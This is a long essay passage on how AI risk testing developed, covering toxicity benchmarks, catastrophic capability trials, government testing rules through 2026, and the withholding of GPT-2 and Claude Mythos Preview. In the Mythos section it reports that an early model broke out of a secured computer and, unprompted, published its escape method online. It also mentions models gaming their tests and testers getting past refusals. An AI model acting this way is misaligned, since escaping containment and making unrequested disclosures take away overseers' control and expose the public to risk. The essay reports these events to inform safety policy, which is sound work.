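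But the general worry was much older than the models. Kenton and colleagues drew on a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and others, which concluded that even an "Oracle AI", a system that can only answer questions, could be dangerous. Tamkin, Keeling and colleagues cited a 2008 argument that an agent with a goal has a reason to stop people from changing it. So when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had been writing for at least eight years about losing control of a system that only produces text.

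They had not applied the idea to real language models, probably because Armstrong and his co-authors had assumed an Oracle at least as intelligent as a human, which GPT-3 obviously was not. In 2021 Kenton and colleagues dropped that assumption to consider existing systems. ARC Evals went further and divided the danger into tasks small enough for a weak model to attempt, such as installing a program on a server.

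That step didn't depend on GPT-4, since the agent program was simple. A test in 2020 would have needed people who took loss of control seriously and were willing to spend months watching a language model fail at routine computer tasks. It isn't obvious who would have paid for the test or published the result.

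## What researchers and companies were rewarded for studying

The need to publish partly explains the delay at universities. It favored questions that a survey or a public dataset could answer, and few researchers had a reason to spend months on a sensitive test that would probably find nothing. But the central early misuse studies came from OpenAI, a company with its own reasons to concentrate on content harm.

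### Who did the work, and on what terms

Nine of the fifteen people who wrote *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* worked at OpenAI. The nine included Alec Radford, first author on the paper that introduced GPT-2, and policy staff such as Miles Brundage and Jack Clark. Five of the other six worked on the Cornell and Middlebury studies.

OpenAI's four university partners got the unreleased model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface for generating text, or both. The agreements took extensive negotiation, and OpenAI published a summary of the terms. Each partner could use the model only for natural language processing research, and only in approved ways that varied by partner. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.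 The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

These terms were understandable for a model that OpenAI thought people might misuse, but they gave academics little reason to look for catastrophic capabilities. A partner that wanted to study a new question might have had to renegotiate its approved uses of the model, and OpenAI was more likely to block a paper the more alarming its findings were. But nothing in *Release Strategies* suggests that any partner proposed a weapons test, so the terms probably reinforced a choice the partners had already made.

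The methods OpenAI's partners used suited their skills and budgets. The Cornell team generated 20 articles with each of three versions of GPT-2, picked the three or four most readable from each set, and asked people whether they believed them. The Middlebury centre had no good way to score ideology, so it looked at the ten most distinctive terms from each of its four fine-tuned models and checked whether software could sort the output by ideology. OpenAI ran its own bias probes by collecting at least 100 outputs per prompt and sorting them by hand, for example by the gender of the criminal. All of this work produced publishable results without a laboratory or a security clearance.

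Access became easier with GPT-3. Researchers from the Middlebury Institute were among those who tried OpenAI's service before its launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. An academic access programme supported a later study there by McGuffie and Newhouse, who also tested what GPT-3 knew. They asked it about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, and the Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group, and judged its answers mostly correct.

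By September 2020, specialists had tested GPT-3's knowledge of a dangerous subject by typing in questions. A chemist with the same access could have asked about nerve agents just as easily.

### How a cheap score spreads

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how readily language models produce rude or hateful text. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages and cut each in half. A model continues each first half 25 times. Perspective, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then scores each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that other people would probably quit the conversation.

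For each model, the researchers reported the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts that produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the prompts that were not themselves toxic.

GPT-2 needed about 0.2 seconds for each continuation, so one machine could generate all 2.5 million in just under six days, and nobody had to read them. Anyone with a new model could repeat the procedure and compare its score with everyone else's.

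Many researchers and companies reused the test or its scoring service, Perspective. Google's *GLaM* (2021) used the same prompts and Perspective to test a new language model. Stanford's HELM, a public comparison that covered 37 models by 2023, also included the test. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and clean their training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

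Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's success largely to convenience. It was free, returned a single number in a tenth of a second, and had Google's reputation behind it. Once it was part of the standard benchmarks, researchers had to keep using it to compare their results with earlier ones, and they did so even after its faults were well known.

One fault was that Jigsaw kept retraining the software, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts and found that the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the text HELM had already collected, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

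For catastrophic risk, a bigger limitation is that the toxicity score hardly changed as models became more capable. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 averaged 0.52, while the smallest GPT-2, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, averaged 0.51. A measure of rudeness doesn't need to track capability, but a company that relied on this score would have had no warning that its models were gaining abilities.

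No comparable score existed for catastrophic capabilities, and building one would have brought little academic credit. Hartmann and colleagues argue that their field treats building measuring instruments as service work and values it less than the results people get with them. They are writing about online abuse, but the same incentive would have discouraged researchers in 2020 from timing people on computer tasks that GPT-3 was bound to fail.

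### What a catastrophic capability test costs

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early test of whether the company's model could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity experts. They first had to define which information was dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate it had to be. The experts used a custom secure interface without the public product's safeguards, and learned how to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic published its general conclusions but withheld the details as "highly sensitive".

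The difficulty is finding people with decades of relevant experience, giving them a model that nobody else may use, and accepting that they can't publish most of what they find. The time isn't an obstacle, since 150 hours is about four weeks of full-time work for one person.

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes other, less obvious difficulties. Some tests need people with security clearances, who may be unable to tell the developer what they found. A model might also output legally controlled information, which could put the testers in legal trouble. Even the outside tests by ARC Evals needed full-time scientific and engineering help from Anthropic's staff.

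The same account shows that tests for content harm can take a lot of work to build. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, took about two person-years, spread across eight people over six months. That is far more than the 150 hours reported for the biology work, although that figure counts only the time spent with experts. But others could then reuse BBQ, and an Anthropic engineer got it running in a week. Experts have to question each new model from scratch, unless someone can turn their questioning into an automated test.

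Reusing a benchmark has its own risks. Anthropic's team was pleased when some of its models got a perfect bias score of 0 on BBQ, but after one of the benchmark's developers asked whether the models were answering the questions, the team found that they were not.

The most demanding tests put people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best available language models with their safety filters switched off.

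Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that a model makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So even a trial this large could not rule out that the models slightly hindered novices, or that they more than doubled their chance of success. The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

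Outside testers also depend on companies for access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Another testing company received a request for a harder hacking benchmark, which would have required buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

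Those are the costs of thorough tests on strong models, which nobody had to pay in 2020. ARC Evals tested text-davinci-003, a publicly available model, with a small amount of code. Cost therefore explains the lack of large trials much better than the lack of small ones.

Even a small test offered an academic little reward. By default, ARC Evals did not publish the capabilities and techniques it discovered, in case they helped someone build a more dangerous system. A nonprofit can adopt that policy much more easily than a doctoral student who needs papers to get a job.

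### What OpenAI learned from its customers

None of this explains OpenAI's own choices. The company controlled its models, could keep results secret, and did not depend on journals. It could have recruited weapons experts for GPT-3, as it later did for GPT-4.

OpenAI also had a business reason to study content. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its output. OpenAI intended the revenue from this service to cover its costs. At launch, it said it would cut off customers for "harassment, spam, radicalization, or astroturfing" (faking a grassroots campaign), all of which are harms done through content.

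OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the first two years of running this service. The company had designed its rules and monitoring around the misuse that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

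OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long articles. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

This experience created a feedback loop that had nothing to do with academic publishing:

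1. Customers used the model in ways that OpenAI had not expected or had thought would be rare.
2. Staff wrote or revised the rules on what customers could do.
3. Engineers built software to detect text that broke the rules, including erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and developed new measures of toxicity.
4. OpenAI used the same software to remove such text from the training data for later models, and the new measures to check whether the removal had worked.

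Responding to its customers' misuse even drew OpenAI away from academic benchmarks. The company complained that some were too narrow, such as those measuring only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped everything under "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those of real customers. OpenAI would have had less reason to replace these tests if academic fashion had been the main influence. But its replacements still measured content, because its customers' misuse consisted of producing content.

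Companies also had a financial reason to study the content of model outputs, because this research could improve the product. OpenAI reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and that customers liked models that produced less harmful or incorrect text. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon mostly protects people who aren't customers, and if it finds a danger, the company has to delay a sale. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in general terms, warning that stronger systems would often take longer to evaluate, at the cost of immediate profit, and said it would invest in safety even when that hurt the business.

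Customer feedback only partly explains the focus on harmful content. OpenAI's work on GPT-2 already concentrated on content harm in 2019, before the company had any API customers. Customers' misuse later strengthened that focus and made it more practical. Commercial incentives made content the default subject but didn't rule out others. OpenAI published its lessons on misuse in March 2022, and in August, while still selling access to its models, it began recruiting the outside experts who would test GPT-4, some of them on weapons and cyberattacks.

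OpenAI's preferences also affected what outsiders studied. In the same 2022 account, the company described offering subsidised use of its models to researchers working on topics of particular interest to it, "such as bias and misuse". Misuse could have included weapons, but OpenAI used the word to mean spam, propaganda and abuse.

### Whether present harms deserved the effort

Some critics would say that researchers were right to study content harm and should be criticized only for their methods. The best-known work on this side is the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argued that large language models absorb racist, sexist and other dominant views from web text and repeat them fluently enough for readers to take them seriously. They also argued that the environmental harm from training falls on the people least likely to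 benefit. They wanted researchers to put more effort into choosing and documenting training data carefully and less into building ever larger models.

The paper supports an argument for putting these present harms first, although it did not weigh them against possible catastrophes. The harms affect identifiable people, often people who already face discrimination. Researchers can observe and measure these harms and test remedies. In 2021, no language model could do much to cause a catastrophe, and money and attention spent on that possibility could not go to people the technology was already hurting.

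This seems right as a view about how to divide most of the effort in 2021, but the period's popular measures didn't necessarily serve those people well. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Jigsaw's own early tests found that Perspective rated sentences like "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also flagged African-American English too often and missed much of the hatred aimed at minorities. Companies that filtered training data with it removed some of the language of the people they were supposed to protect. Because the score was easy to get, researchers moved toward studying content harm in general, and then away from the slower work that Bender and her colleagues had asked for.

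People worried about larger risks reply that a small chance of a great many deaths can outweigh a common but limited harm, and that preparation has to start before the danger is visible. Anthropic made the second point in July 2023, when it said the effect of its models on biological risk was probably still small but growing fast. It worried that serious risks could arrive in two to three years, and called the period before then a window for measuring and reducing them.

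That period has now passed, and the evidence is mixed. The laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, so it only weakly supports the biological warning. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. According to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by themselves during a safety test in July 2026. The objection that such risks are speculative is much weaker today than it was in 2021.

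Neither side has changed its position. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of AI doom as another form of hype that distracts from existing harms. Hartmann and colleagues point out that online platforms have cut moderation staff since 2024 while toxic speech has increased, and conclude that independent measurement matters more than ever. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through banks, social media and news organisations, and that getting safety wrong "will hurt people and hurt our institutions". In the same article, Chan warned that models which recognise and game their tests could lead to "full-blown AI doom scenarios in the future".

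Both camps complain that their measurements depend on companies. Chan worries that a developer can refuse access to its next model. Researchers who study online abuse are about to lose their standard tool, Perspective, which will shut down at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. One reason Jigsaw gives is reduced demand.

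## What governments asked for

Governments can compel a company to admit outside testers, and they can pay for tests that no journal or customer would reward. Before 2022, no law in the United States or the European Union required developers to test language models for catastrophic capabilities. The lack of a requirement may not fully explain why developers didn't run such tests, because OpenAI began preparing them for GPT-4 almost a year before the White House first secured commitments to run them.

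### The 2019 hearing on deepfakes

American politicians asked about language models before 2022. On 13 June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the House Intelligence Committee held a public hearing on deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, images and recordings made with AI. The chairman, Adam Schiff, opened with three scenarios. In the first two, a hostile state fakes a video of a candidate taking a bribe, and a hacker fakes a recording of two world leaders. In the third, a troll farm uses "text-generating algorithms" to flood social media with false news, which is almost exactly what OpenAI feared from GPT-2.

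After that, the members hardly mentioned text. In the transcript of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), they ask how long an expert needs to spot a fake video, whether social media companies should be liable for what users post, and whether the United States could extradite foreign forgers. Some of the harms discussed were physical, but these also depended on somebody believing a fake. Clint Watts, who studied influence operations, warned that fake videos could set off violence against American diplomats and soldiers abroad, much as false messages on WhatsApp had fuelled violence in India.

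One exchange came close to a broader question. Brad Wenstrup, a Republican member, said the Wright brothers surely never imagined someone flying a plane into a building to kill people. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and one of the four witnesses, replied that inventors find such effects hard to foresee, so a third party should measure the technology's progress. The next witness returned to the subject of labelling fake videos.

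Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, went further and proposed that the government hire people to measure AI progress "in domains deemed important to national security". He also admitted that OpenAI didn't know how to gather evidence systematically about the threat from GPT-2. He suggested studying how other fields anticipate misuse, such as nuclear weapons and gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. He wanted AI researchers to learn from these fields, but did not suggest that a language model might help someone build a weapon.

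If Congress had taken up Clark's proposal, a government team might have been testing language models years before anyone else did. The measurements Clark described in detail were of how well AI could generate fake media and how well other software could detect it, so the team probably wouldn't have started with weapons.

The committee can't have steered OpenAI towards fake content, because the company had already chosen that subject in February. The hearing is also only a partial record of what officials wanted to know. Schiff reminded members that they could discuss only unclassified matters, so some may have asked about weapons in private.

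### The EU's 2021 draft

In April 2021 the European Commission published a draft of its AI Act, which it called the first legal framework on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) describes its purpose as addressing the risks of specific uses, which the draft sorted into four levels:

1. *Unacceptable risk*: the law would ban the use.
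2. *High risk*: the system would have to meet mandatory requirements.
3. *Limited risk*: transparency rules would apply. A chatbot, for example, would have to tell people that they were talking to a machine.
4. *Minimal risk*: the law would not intervene.

The Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into the last group. Its announcement, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, gives video games and spam filters as examples.

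Under this scheme, a company that used GPT-3 to screen job applicants would have faced strict requirements, while one that used it to write video game dialogue would have faced almost none. OpenAI would have had no duties just for building a general-purpose model. Nobody sells a language model as a tool for making nerve agents, so a regulator working from a list of intended uses had no reason to ask whether a model could help make them.

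Sorting by use works well for software that does one job, but badly for a model like GPT-3, whose users choose the task. General-purpose models already existed when the Commission published its draft, 11 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but few products depended on them. The draft's most obvious concern about language models was again that people might be deceived by what they read.

### What governments required from 2023

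Officials began asking for catastrophic capability tests in 2023. The table lists the main measures.

| Start | Measure | What it required of testing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Internal and outside testing before release, including for weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | No |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the government on the results of safety tests | Yes, until January 2025 |
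| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | Nothing by law; government staff test models that companies share | No |
| August 2025 | EU duties for models with systemic risk | Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Yes, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| January 2026 | California's frontier-AI law | Published policies on assessing catastrophic risk, and summaries of the results | Yes |
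| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Government access to test models with advanced cyber capabilities | No |

Seven companies made the July 2023 commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy themselves, and to test for older concerns such as bias. The commitments covered only future models more powerful than those already available, and GPT-4 was listed among the available ones. The White House was therefore asking companies to test future models in roughly the way OpenAI had already tested GPT-4.

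President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of this compulsory. It required developers to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that probably no existing model had reached. Until the government wrote its planned guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, self-replication and some other subjects, so a company that had run no tests would have had no results to report.

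The UK hired its own testers. At an international summit in November 2023, it announced the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which built on a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Companies give the institute access voluntarily. Government testers can hold security clearances and use classified knowledge, which removes two of the obstacles Anthropic described in 2023. The American standards agency, NIST, later signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't require anyone to publish the tests and left out other leading developers.

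Unlike the 2021 draft, the EU's final law regulates some models directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also agree to elicit a model's full abilities and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but the law's duties still apply to companies that don't sign.

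California's law, signed in September 2025, lets developers choose their tests. Large developers must publish a policy on how they assess catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A test can therefore be relevant to the law even if it does not concern extreme harm as Shevlane and colleagues define it.

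### The position in late 2026

The EU's duties had applied for a year before they became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fine can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

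The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its ability to learn about problems is also uncertain. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post (高).

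American federal policy moved in another direction. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. In June 2026 he signed a new order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the following process:

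1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

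An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tech Policy Press notes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

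The order's tests are much closer to a catastrophic capability test than anything the House committee discussed in 2019, and they include a threshold. But they cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at advising on pathogens and poor at hacking would not qualify. The threshold is also secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers.

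The companies' side of the process is hardly clearer. The White House finished the framework for it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sources told Axios that the framework excludes open models (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters most for these models.

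According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that declines the voluntary review therefore can't assume that the government won't intervene.

Congress had not passed a general testing requirement by mid-September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits of advanced developers, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, the law could strengthen federal testing while removing California's requirements.

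### Tests first, rules afterwards

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, 11 months before the White House commitments. Anthropic's six months of work with biosecurity experts must also have started before them, since the company described it in July 2023. None of the measures in the table can have caused these tests.

The influence seems to have run mostly from evaluators to governments. Self-replication is the clearest case. ARC Evals chose it as a subject in 2022, and within about a year it appeared in the White House commitments and then in Biden's executive order. Officials seem unlikely to have thought of it independently. Governments could ask for these tests partly because someone had already shown what one looked like.

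Government demand probably did more to spread testing to other companies. Amazon signed the White House commitments in 2023 and reported its large uplift trial in 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety policies with thresholds for severe risks. Some might have done so anyway, because competitors were doing it and customers had started to ask. But a public promise to a government gives a company's safety staff something to cite when a test could delay a release.

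It is less clear whether official demand made tests harder to drop, because Biden's order was itself easily revoked. Testing continued after the revocation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both kept policies that required it. But this is only rough evidence of what happens when a requirement is removed, because the companies still faced EU duties due to start less than seven months later.

Manipulation is the best evidence that law can preserve a test. A few months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the EU's code listed harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI's 2026 document on complying with the new laws then covered the subject again, very likely because of European law.

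California's law gives weaker protection because a developer can still loosen its own thresholds, though it must publish the new policy and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement at least addresses SaferAI's complaint about companies that change their commitments without explanation.

### Were companies preparing for regulation?

A company might run tests before any law requires them because it expects a law and wants to influence or prepare for it. If so, the dates alone don't rule out government pressure as a cause.

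There is some evidence that OpenAI expected regulation. In his 2019 statement, Clark wrote that "large-scale regulation" would probably need consideration as the technology evolved. He also said that OpenAI needed a stable policymaking environment, and that learning to deal with fake media would help everyone prepare for later AI capabilities. Companies have an incentive to show legislators that they take them seriously, so these public remarks are weak evidence of why OpenAI made particular decisions.

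The same remarks also count against the explanation. OpenAI already expected regulation in 2019, yet it kept studying mainly content harm for the next three years. The expectation could help explain why the company spent money on safety testing at all, but something else must have changed what the tests covered. The Commission's draft wouldn't have changed it either. A company preparing for it in August 2022 had reason to work on chatbot notices and on paperwork for customers in high-risk fields such as recruitment, but no obvious reason to look for experts on nuclear weapons.

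When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the company already had results to discuss. He proposed a licensing agency and a set of safety standards based on dangerous capability evaluations, and gave the example of testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Four years earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress to help measure fake media. Both times, the company recommended that the government measure what OpenAI was already studying.

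## GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: two withheld models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the public because it was too good at breaking into software. OpenAI had made much the same decision about GPT-2 seven years earlier. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who are all named on the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. Most of the conditions that were supposedly missing in 2019 were present by 2026, so comparing the two decisions shows what difference those conditions make.

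### GPT-2: the reasons and the reaction

OpenAI said it was worried that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The evidence it published with the announcement was scores on standard language tasks and some sample texts. GPT-2 wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on highly technical ones. None of this measured how useful the model would be to a propagandist. The surveys of readers came after OpenAI had decided to withhold the model.

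OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other researchers to reproduce the model and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

Academics who worked on language were mostly unimpressed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the next day that they objected that GPT-2 was just a larger version of an existing model, and that OpenAI was holding it back to get press coverage. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release it, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). The decision also broke with custom. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, explains that AI researchers routinely share their code and models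 so that others can check and build on their results.

Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, took OpenAI's worry more seriously. He compared the delay to the practice in computer security of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details. But he also estimated that copying GPT-2 would take ten rented servers for a month at about $5,300 each, or roughly $50,000, and that trial and error might double that. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

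By August, OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Shevlane's thesis describes a reproduction by an undergraduate. Other developers had released larger models by November, when OpenAI published the full version. By then, OpenAI was keeping to its schedule mainly to give others an example of a complete staged release.

### What Anthropic measured

A cyberattack usually needs a flaw in some software and an *exploit*, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. Earlier models were already fairly good at finding flaws, but Mythos Preview was also good at writing exploits.

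*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). When Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

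Carlini and colleagues also used the model to look for unreported flaws. It found thousands that they considered serious, including some in every major operating system and browser. Outside contractors checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. At the time of the announcement, software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic couldn't safely describe the rest. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some findings so that outsiders could later confirm it had them in April.

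Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This suggests a large uplift for novices, but it is an anecdote with no comparison group.

The British government's AI Security Institute provided a more independent check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no one defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

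### A decision outside the thresholds

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy:

- *Known chemical and biological weapons.* Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether the model had passed this threshold, and applied safeguards anyway.
- *New chemical and biological weapons.* It concluded that the model had not passed. In a trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical shortcomings.
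- *Sabotage by the model itself.* This threshold applied, as it had to some earlier models. Anthropic judged the risk very low but higher than before.
- *Automated research.* Anthropic concluded that the model had not passed, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

None of the four covers cyberattacks. A footnote in the system card confirms that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had spent more than two years writing and revising thresholds, then withheld a model because of an ability they did not cover. So a threshold can't have been necessary for the decision. The policy may still have helped indirectly, since it gave the company staff and habits for testing models before release.

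Anthropic did have a threat model for cyberattacks. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers would use them to fix flaws before releasing new code. The danger was that, before then, attackers could exploit old flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, add that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack.

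The company also examined what the model might do on its own. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a new model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. In a later test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

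### Who got access, and how wider release followed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Giving maintainers the model first followed from the threat model, in which the danger is that attackers find a flaw before the maintainers do.

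Delaying release was therefore more useful for Claude Mythos Preview than for GPT-2. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the update, an attacker gains nothing by using a later model to find it. There is no similar fix for the public's willingness to believe a news article.

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. By then its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor of the same class, to the general public. Separate programs screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Participants in an outside bounty scheme found no general method of defeating these safeguards in more than 1,000 hours, though the AI Security Institute made some progress towards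 one. Anthropic gave vetted partners the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, called Mythos 5.

The public release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, DW reported. Anthropic took the models offline and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. In December, Mythos 5.2, the most capable version for hacking and biology, was still available only to vetted organisations (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*), while anyone could use its safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.2.

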